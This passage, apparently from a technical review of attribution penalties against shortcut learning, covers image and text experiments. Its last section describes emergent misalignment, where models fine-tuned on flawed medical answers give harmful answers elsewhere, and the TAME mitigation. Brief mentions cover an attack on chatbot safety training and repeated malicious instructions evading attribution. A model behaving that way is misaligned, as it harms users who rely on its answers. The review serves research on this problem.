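| R3 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

Shuffling raised AUC in both tasks while the overlap fell slightly. For pneumonia, the ordinary network relied on the beam direction and ranked most patients the wrong way round, giving an AUC of 0.20. GradMask had the best overlap and removed that bias, or at least balanced it out, but its AUC was no better than guessing. Across all their training runs, Viviano and colleagues found that overlap and AUC rose together on simple synthetic images but not on X-rays.

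When the beam direction no longer predicted pneumonia, editing the images lowered the score, while the gradient penalties barely changed it. The ordinary network scored 0.76, the gradient penalties GradMask and R3 0.75, the discriminator method 0.65, ActDiff 0.60 and the network trained on shuffled images 0.50. A developer who isn't sure that there is a shortcut would therefore risk much less with a gradient penalty than by editing the images.

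Poor masks probably explain part of the mismatch. Zech and colleagues found that most regions of an X-ray can be used to identify the hospital, so masking the edges still leaves many clues in the middle. Viviano and colleagues acknowledge that shortcuts inside the relevant region could explain their results. Poor masks don't explain the results for the squares and backgrounds in the clothing experiment, because the mask there covered the entire shortcut.

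### Suppressing one of two shortcuts

A mask can also miss a second shortcut altogether. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022), which Ghitu and colleagues cite on this problem, introduced the UrbanCars dataset to test what happens then. The task is to tell city cars from country cars. In the training images, the background matches the kind of car 95% of the time, and so does an object next to the car, such as a fire hydrant or a cow.

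One of the methods they tested was *group DRO*, which sorts the training images into groups $g$ by label and shortcut and minimises the loss on the worst group instead of the average:

$$\min_\theta \max_g \; \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f^\theta(x), y) \,\big|\, g\big]$$

The table shows how many points of accuracy the network loses when one or both shortcuts point to the wrong answer, compared with its accuracy on images like those in training.

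| Labels given to group DRO | Background misleads | Object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Object only | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Background only | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Both | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

With labels for the object alone, the object had almost no effect, but misleading backgrounds hurt performance twice as much. When the background was labeled too, both hurt performance less than with ordinary training. This supports the usual reply that incomplete annotation is to blame. Li and colleagues tested group labels and data augmentation rather than attribution penalties, so applying their result to incomplete masks is a plausible extrapolation.

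Li and colleagues tested four methods with labels for only one of the two shortcuts at a time. In all eight cases, accuracy on the hardest images, where both shortcuts mislead, was higher than with ordinary training.

*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) explains both effects with a linear model in which each feature adds or subtracts a fixed amount of evidence. Suppose the car's shape contributes 1, the background 2 and the object 2.5. When only the object misleads, the total for the correct answer is $1 + 2 - 2.5 = 0.5$, so the network is right. If training removes the background's influence, the total becomes $1 - 2.5 = -1.5$, and the network is wrong. The network relies on the object as much as before, but the background no longer offsets it. When both mislead, removing the background's influence improves the total from $1 - 2 - 2.5 = -3.5$ to $-1.5$.

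In this model, suppressing more shortcuts during training never worsens performance on the worst group, and the network classifies every group correctly once the shape outweighs all the remaining shortcuts combined. If the shape were worth 3 instead of 1, suppressing only the background would be enough. Alavi derives this for edited training data. In the logistic version of the model, it also holds for an attribution penalty strong enough to reduce the background's weight to zero, because the best weights for the other features don't depend on the background.

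Experiments with a ResNet-50 on photographs of birds fit the model. The shortcuts were the background and a watermark. When Alavi randomised only the background, accuracy on images with a misleading watermark fell from 97.3% to 93.5%, while worst-group accuracy rose from 66.5% to 93.4%. Randomising both raised it to 98.2%.

### Where masks come from

Someone has to notice the hospital tag before they can mask it. A mask over everything outside the lungs covers even the shortcuts there that nobody has noticed. The clothing experiment used this kind of mask, but its much larger area is a disadvantage for Cert-R4.

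Viviano and colleagues note that expert masks exist only in some fields and can be expensive. If each mask took 30 seconds to draw, masking 20,000 images would take 167 hours, and masking a fifth of them would take 33. R4 can work with masks on 20% of the images, which would matter most in medicine, because a radiologist's time costs far more than that of someone outlining birds.

Segmentation models can outline common objects, such as cars or birds, automatically. They are most useful when the relevant region is one of these objects and the developer doesn't need to know what the shortcut is. A developer who wants to mask the shortcut itself first needs a description of it, which vision-language models can suggest.

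Alavi had such a model write captions for two sets of images, those the classifier got wrong or classified with low confidence and those it got right with high confidence. A language model turned the differences between the sets into hypotheses, such as "the background matters". An editing program then changed the suspected feature, and Alavi kept the hypothesis if this edit changed the classifier's output more than a comparable irrelevant edit did. This procedure identified the background and the watermark in the bird photographs, and both shortcuts in UrbanCars. On one of the other datasets, its hypotheses didn't match any of the keywords chosen in advance.

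A developer could pass the same descriptions to a segmentation model and use the output as masks for R3 or R4, though Alavi tested only edits. However, the vision-language model may have learned the same shortcut. Li and colleagues found that many ImageNet photographs of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters. In their tests, adding a watermark to photographs of cartons raised accuracy on cartons by 40 points for an ordinary ResNet-50 and by 12 to 16 points for CLIP, which had learned from images and text on the web.

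### Shortcuts that nobody has noticed

Ross and colleagues, and later Schramowski and colleagues, proposed that a person look at heatmaps and correct whatever seems wrong. This assumes that people recognise a shortcut when they see one. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this assumption in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in one class of the training images. To check whether a network used the signal, they added it to images of other classes and counted how often the prediction switched to the class it was planted in. They called a network "spurious" if this happened more than 85% of the time and "normal" if less than 10%.

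Heatmaps revealed the tag and the stripes when the researchers knew what to look for and had images that contained them, but were less effective for the blur. On images without the planted signal, heatmaps from spurious networks didn't reliably differ from those of normal ones, so someone who looked only at such images would probably see nothing wrong. Heatmaps also produced false alarms, highlighting the signal even in networks that didn't use it.

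Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. People who hadn't heard about the possible shortcut failed to detect it with any of the three kinds of explanation. Among those who had, SmoothGrad heatmaps didn't help. Only a method that scores named concepts helped them, and only when the shortcut was visible. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, argues that some explanations may detect unknown shortcuts.

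More recent models pose the same problem. *GridVQA-X* (Belsare, Nikhil and colleagues, 2026) trained two vision-language models with the same architecture to answer questions such as whether a red square is to the left of a blue circle. One learned to check the position, and the other to look for a red square anywhere in the image, which always gave the right answer in its training data. Widely used explanation methods failed to tell the two models apart.

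Some shortcuts cannot be outlined in an image. *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?* (2025) reports that a ResNet-50 still recognised at least 60% of the images in some classes, including airliners and zebras, when the images were filtered to keep only selected spatial frequencies, which amount to certain textures. A texture can cover the whole object, as the tint did in the clothing experiment. *MiMu* (2025), a method for reducing several shortcuts at once in transformers, may have the same difficulty because a single image patch or word can contain more than one shortcut.

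No algorithm can find every shortcut from the training data alone. If the hospital tag and the cloudiness of the lungs both predict pneumonia perfectly, the data are equally consistent with either being the real sign of disease. Alavi cites a proof of this by Lin and colleagues. The information needed to tell them apart must come from another source, such as a radiologist, a second hospital or a vision-language model that has learned about pneumonia.

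### Edited data and balanced groups

Attribution penalties, edited data and group-balanced training require this information in different forms:

| Approach | What the developer needs in advance | Where it has trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution penalty | Masks for at least some training images | Shortcuts that overlap with the relevant features |
| Edited data | A way to change the shortcut without changing the correct label | Edits that damage the relevant features or leave the shortcut in place |
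| Group-balanced training | A label for the shortcut on each training image, or on a smaller separate set | Rare or empty groups, and shortcuts without labels |

Group labels are quicker to collect than masks, since an annotator only records whether a tag is present, and they work as easily for a tint or a scanner's grain. But each added shortcut doubles the number of groups. In one of Alavi's experiments, 8,000 training images of cats and dogs had four shortcuts, each right 95% of the time. The expected number of images with all four shortcuts wrong is only 0.05, so group DRO would probably have no images from that group to balance. Group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 34.4%, compared with 71.3% for edited data.

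Some methods, such as *Just Train Twice*, try to infer the groups. It trains a network briefly and then gives more weight to the images the network got wrong. On UrbanCars, Li and colleagues found that networks learned the background in the first pass through the data and relied more on the object after the second. Stopping the brief initial training after one pass therefore made the final network rely less on the background and more on the object, and stopping it after two did the opposite.

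Edited data worked best when the edits were exact. Worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars was 20.0% with ordinary training and 80.5% with group DRO. It reached 94.1% when Alavi swapped backgrounds and objects using the original cut-outs. Few real datasets come with cut-outs, and worst-group accuracy was 72.0% when an image generator made the edits. Across the datasets where Alavi could check, only 14–43% of the edits that passed an automatic check had changed the kind of background.

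Edits that change the relevant feature are worse than edits that do nothing. Alavi randomised the backgrounds in the bird photographs and, in 5% of the edits, replaced the bird with one of the other class while keeping the old label. Worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4%. An attribution penalty avoids this risk because it adds no mislabelled images, although an enlarged mask can suppress the relevant features.

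*Localized Shortcut Removal* (2022) trains a second network to edit out the shortcut, so nobody has to draw a mask. This almost completely removed the effect of a coloured dot on CIFAR-10 images. On ImageNet photographs with a planted watermark, it raised accuracy from 52.4% to 61.0%, well short of the 78.9% the classifier reached without a watermark. The best setting for a small dot was close to the share of the image the dot covered, so the developer still needs a rough idea of the shortcut's size.

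The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) criticizes how rarely researchers compare these families of methods. That is still true of R4. Ghitu and colleagues compared it only with other methods that use masks, and Alavi included no attribution penalty. For a hospital tag with a good mask, painting over the tag or swapping it between images takes less computation than R4 and has better evidence. R4 would be more useful where a realistic replacement is hard to make, as with a chest drain that lies across the lungs, but there the mask also covers some of the tissue needed for the prediction.

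## Guiding language models by attribution

Attributions and masks are harder to define for text than for images. This complicates guidance, even though text can be easier to edit. Swapping a name in a film review, for example, is easier than convincingly replacing a chest drain in an X-ray. Most experiments so far have used small models.

### Words instead of pixels

A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers called an *embedding* for each one. BERT's embeddings have 768 numbers. A token can't change slightly, so researchers differentiate the output with respect to its embedding $e_i$ and condense the 768 derivatives into one score. Two common choices are

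$$\|\nabla_{e_i} f\| \qquad \text{and} \qquad e_i^\top \nabla_{e_i} f$$

The length of the gradient measures how sensitive the output is to small movements of the embedding in any direction. The product of the gradient and the embedding, called *gradient × input*, estimates the effect of shrinking the embedding to zero. The two can differ, as when an embedding is $(1, 0)$ and its gradient is $(0, 5)$, so the length is 5 and the product is 0.

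Almost no point near a word's embedding is the embedding of another word. A "small change" to a text therefore usually means replacing a word, and even one replacement can reverse the meaning, as when "good" becomes "bad". To search for the worst gradient near a review, a developer first needs a list of words that can replace each other without changing the right answer.

Masks have a similar problem, because the relevance of a word depends on its sentence. "Spielberg" is neutral in "Spielberg directed it" but is part of the praise in "worthy of Spielberg". A mask built from a word list marks both uses as irrelevant.

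Human annotation takes context into account, but annotators mark very different amounts of text. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2025) used datasets in which people had marked the words that justify each label. These words made up 46% of the text in film-review snippets and 19% in a hate-speech dataset. Where several people had annotated the same hate-speech post, Kamp and colleagues had to choose between the words that anyone had marked and only those that everyone had marked.

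### A planted name in film reviews

Ghitu and colleagues tested R3 and R4 on *Decoy-IMDB*, a set of 50,000 film reviews labelled positive or negative. They put "spielberg" in front of every positive training review and "jonah" in front of every negative one. They inserted one of the two names, chosen at random, at a random position in each test review. They fine-tuned BERT and used an existing method to list the words the model should ignore.

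For R3, they penalised the gradient of the loss with respect to the embeddings of the listed words. For R4, they looked for larger gradients by replacing listed words with other words from the list. Rand-R4 does this at random several times and keeps the largest value of each gradient entry. Adv-R4 goes through the listed words in a review one at a time:

1. It tries every word on the list in that position.
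2. It keeps the word that gives the longest gradient there.
3. It leaves that word in place and moves on to the next listed word.

The penalty is then computed on the altered review. The search is based partly on an attack that Zou and colleagues designed against the safety training of chatbots. Smooth-R3 instead replaces random words anywhere in the review and averages the gradients.

| Training | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
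|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 50.0 ± 0.0 | 0.1 ± 0.0 |
| R3 | 71.4 ± 2.3 | 64.7 ± 19.7 |
| Smooth-R3 | 74.0 ± 3.8 | 68.6 ± 25.3 |
| Rand-R4 | 78.2 ± 3.6 | 74.0 ± 5.4 |
| Adv-R4 | 86.8 ± 2.7 | 83.0 ± 12.3 |

Ghitu and colleagues don't define the groups for this dataset. If a group is a combination of label and name, 0.1% means that the ordinary network almost always followed the name. If the groups are just the two labels, a network that followed the name would score about 50% on each, because the test names are random. So 0.1% would mean that the network gave nearly every test review the same label, perhaps because it had learned to look for the name only at the start. Either way, it learned almost nothing useful from the reviews.

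The spreads are large. After the same correction as for the image datasets, the worst group in a typical run scores about 55% for R3, 54% for Smooth-R3, 73% for Rand-R4 and 77% for Adv-R4. R4 still clearly outperforms R3, but Adv-R4's lead over Rand-R4 shrinks from 9 points to about 3.

Part of R4's advantage may come from penalising the gradient of the loss. Suppose the name alone decides the answer, with a logit of 7 for "spielberg" and −7 for "jonah". On a positive training review, the network gives the correct label a probability of 0.9991, and the gradient of the loss is only 0.0009 times the gradient of the logit, so R3 would hardly penalise this network. If R4 swaps in "jonah" and keeps the label, the network is confidently wrong, and the factor rises about 1,100-fold to 0.9991. The original R3 avoided this problem by differentiating the log-probabilities of all the classes.

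R4's guarantee for images doesn't hold for text. The guarantee requires a small gradient at every point on the straight line between two inputs, but the text version checks the gradient only at real words. Suppose the output follows the earlier cubic, $3z^2 - 2z^3$, as the embedding moves from "jonah" at $z = 0$ to "spielberg" at $z = 1$. The gradient is zero at both words, so if these were the only words on the list, Adv-R4 would give no penalty, although swapping the names changes the output by 1.

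There is also no certified version for text. Ghitu and colleagues report no Decoy-IMDB results for Cert-R4 or IBP-Ex, whose interval bounds were already too loose for a ResNet-18.

The comparison also omits two simple alternatives. A developer who has the list could delete its words from every review, or train on copies with the names swapped and the labels unchanged. Both would take less compute than R4 and might work just as well on this dataset.

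### Automatic masks and larger models

In *Attribution-Guided Masking for Robust Cross-Domain Sentiment Classification*, Harkare, Suresh Babu and Kulkarni (2026) tried to avoid word lists. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a model about the size of BERT. Their method flags the quarter of tokens in each text with the highest gradient × input scores and penalises the squares of those scores. This rule doesn't distinguish shortcuts from evidence, so it could easily penalise "excellent" in "an excellent film".

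In the hardest test, Harkare and colleagues trained on reviews of films, products and hotels and tested on tweets. Their method's F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, was 0.706 on the tweets. Four established methods for new domains scored between 0.688 and 0.707, and they acknowledge that the best methods are statistically indistinguishable. Flagging random tokens gave a slightly larger drop in F1 from the reviews to the tweets (0.261 against 0.244), which is weak evidence that the attribution scores help choose the tokens. The paper doesn't compare the method with ordinary training on the same three sources.

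They also compute the scores at the network's last layer, where attention has already mixed information between positions, so a score at the position of "film" may reflect other words. If the classifier uses only the final state of a special marker at the start of the text, as their description suggests, the gradient at every other position would be exactly zero, and the penalty couldn't target any word.

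Kamp and colleagues instead trained attention weights to match the words people had marked. They tested four models with 110 to 160 million parameters on six datasets. This sometimes improved accuracy on new topics, notably for BERT, but the results varied with the task and the model.

The largest language model trained with any kind of attribution penalty appears to be Llama-2-7B, which has about 60 times as many parameters as BERT. According to Kamp and colleagues, Xie and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned it with a penalty on its attention weights to produce more faithful explanations. We therefore can't tell from their result whether a penalty can stop a model of that size from using a shortcut. Attention is also a risky target, because a small change in the input can make softmax weights jump from one position to another. For penalties on input gradients, the largest models found are RoBERTa-base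 and BERT.

### Repeated text

A chatbot writes its answer one token at a time, and each token has its own attribution over the tokens before it. Removing earlier tokens and measuring the effect shows directly which ones mattered, but it takes a lot of compute. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) describe simple averages of attention weights as unreliable. They used a sample of removals to learn how much weight to give each attention head. The resulting scores were about as reliable as those from many removals and took much less compute.

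Scoring tokens by removing them one at a time fails when a prompt states the same fact twice. Each copy can get a score of zero because the other copy remains, as with the duplicate hospital stamps in an earlier section. An attacker can disturb the heatmaps of vision-language models, but ordinary repetition in a long prompt is enough to make an attribution misleading.

Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, studied this by duplicating, paraphrasing and reordering parts of prompts in ways that left the output of GPT-2 unchanged. They propose a score called RISE, which is proportional to

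$$I(C_i;\, T \mid C_{\setminus i})$$

This is the *conditional mutual information* between one part of the prompt, $C_i$, and the next token, $T$. It measures how much $C_i$ reveals about $T$ to someone who already knows the rest of the prompt, $C_{\setminus i}$. If two parts are exact copies, both score zero. Sengupta and colleagues count this as an advantage, because repeating something doesn't make it more important. But if a malicious instruction appears twice in a prompt and the model obeys it, the scores would not identify the instruction as the cause.

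They conclude that RISE gives more stable explanations than removing parts of the prompt, but their measurements don't support this. On 20 examples, the rank correlation between explanations before and after the prompt changed was 0.31 for RISE, 0.68 for attention and 0.81 for removal. They reasonably argue that RISE should move credit away from redundant copies, but attention also split less credit across duplicates (0.29 against 0.50 for RISE, where lower is better). In a second test on 30 examples, RISE and removing one part at a time scored identically to every reported digit.

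In one of their examples, removal-based attribution gave the user's question 92% of the credit, while RISE gave it almost none. They consider the 92% a flaw because deleting the question disrupts the answer regardless of the evidence. But the model relies on the question, so a score near zero is also misleading.

These results suggest that anyone who masks a repeated phrase should mask every copy. To test whether the model relies on the phrase, they should also remove all the copies together.

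### Attributions as a warning sign

Developers could use attributions to monitor a model during fine-tuning without adding them to the loss. In *Reasoning Stabilization Point*, Dhayalkar (2026) fine-tuned two small models, DistilBERT and MiniLM, for five epochs (passes through the training data). After each epoch $t$, he computed gradient × input on the same 500 examples and measured the *drift* $D_t$, one minus the average rank correlation with the previous epoch's scores. He then looked for the earliest epoch at which the average drift over two epochs was no higher than the run's median drift.

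In every setting, this was the third epoch. The definition guarantees this result whenever drift falls steadily, though Dhayalkar takes it as evidence that a model's reasons settle early. Five epochs give four drift values, $D_2$ to $D_5$. If each is lower than the last, the median is $(D_3 + D_4)/2$, which is also the average drift over the two epochs starting at the third. The method would therefore choose epoch 3 even if the attributions were still changing a lot.

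Dhayalkar's shortcut experiment is more useful. He put a marker that matched the label in front of 80% of the training texts and tracked the marker's share of the total attribution. The share peaked around the third epoch, while accuracy on texts without markers stayed high. Accuracy could still have hinted at the problem, since its peak was between 1.3 and 4.4 points lower than in training without markers. But he infers reliance on the marker only from the attributions. He could have measured it directly by adding the wrong marker to test texts and counting the changed predictions.

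Harkare and colleagues found no such warning in a related test. They compared each model's average attributions on familiar and unfamiliar kinds of text, expecting a larger difference to go with a larger loss of accuracy. The correlation was 0.21 in one version of the test and 0.007 in another.

Attributions can also help explain individual errors. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, collected 926 failures of small Qwen3 models on standard tests of instruction following, mathematics, coding and multi-step tasks. They attributed the difference between the logits of the first wrong token and a better alternative, which cancels any function added to both logits. Only about 200 of the failures had a clear enough pair of tokens for the analysis, and they found the attributions informative for only some of these.

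### Removing training tokens from the loss

*TAME* (Masud and Parvez, 2026) applies token scores to a larger problem than a planted name: *emergent misalignment*, in which a model fine-tuned on narrow, flawed data starts to behave harmfully in unrelated areas. Betley and colleagues first reported this in models that had learned to write insecure code. Masud and Parvez used 6,849 medical questions with fluent but wrong answers, and asked which tokens in the answers cause the wider harm.

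They started with a public 8-billion-parameter Llama model that someone had already fine-tuned on this kind of data. For each answer token $y_i$, they compared its probability before and after that fine-tuning:

$$s_i = \log p_{\text{after}}(y_i) - \log p_{\text{before}}(y_i)$$

If fine-tuning raises the probability of "completely" from 0.02 to 0.2, its score is $\log 10 = 2.3$. They then fine-tuned a fresh 1-billion-parameter Llama model on the same answers, but left the highest-scoring 40% of tokens out of the loss. The model still saw those tokens in the text but was not trained to produce them.

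TAME is quite different from an attribution penalty, which scores input features and includes those scores in the loss. TAME scores the tokens a model is trained to output, by how much an earlier fine-tuning run raised their probability. It uses the scores only to decide which tokens to leave out of the loss, so it doesn't show or control which parts of a prompt the model relies on. It also requires a model already trained on the flawed data.

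To measure misalignment, Masud and Parvez asked each model eight non-medical questions 100 times, and GPT-4o judged the answers. They repeated the experiment with Qwen models. The table shows the share of misaligned answers.

| Tokens left out of the loss | Llama, 1B | Qwen, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6% | 4.5% |
| Random 40% | 8.0% | 6.4% |
| Highest-scoring 40% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

The choice of tokens matters, but the random mask isn't a fully fair control. A log-probability can't rise above zero, so a token's score can't exceed $-\log p_{\text{before}}$, its loss before fine-tuning. A token that had a probability of 0.9 can score at most 0.105. The top 40% therefore tend to be tokens to which the original model gave low probability, and these contribute most of the loss. The random mask removes the same number of tokens but less of the training signal, as Masud and Parvez acknowledge.

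*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes a similar effect in methods that trace a model's output back to whole training documents. The derivative of a token's log-probability, $\log p$, with respect to its logit is $1 - p$, so useful tokens that the model already predicts confidently get almost no credit. Using the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, instead makes this derivative 1 at every probability.

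The guided Llama model's average alignment score was 93.5 out of 100, close to the original model's 95.2 and well above the 74.1 after full fine-tuning, but this may simply be because it learned less from the bad advice. On held-out flawed medical answers, its *perplexity* (roughly the number of equally likely tokens it was choosing between) was 12.5, compared with 6.3 after full fine-tuning. The gap was small for medical terms and large for words that express certainty or play down risk. This suggests the model learned some of the medical content without the overconfident tone, though part of the difference is automatic because a model gets no practice at writing masked words. The misalignment test had no medical questions, so it doesn't show whether the model would still give dangerous medical advice.

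In the Llama model, high scores went disproportionately to words such as "completely", "perfectly" and "safe", even after Masud and Parvez allowed for how predictable each word was. In Qwen, most of this pattern disappeared after the same adjustment. So it's unclear whether overconfident wording causes the wider misalignment, even though leaving out high-scoring tokens worked in both families. Masud and Parvez call their study preliminary. It covers one kind of bad advice, with one training run per condition and models of at most 1.5 billion parameters. They also didn't test whether leaving out fewer than 40% of the tokens would be enough.
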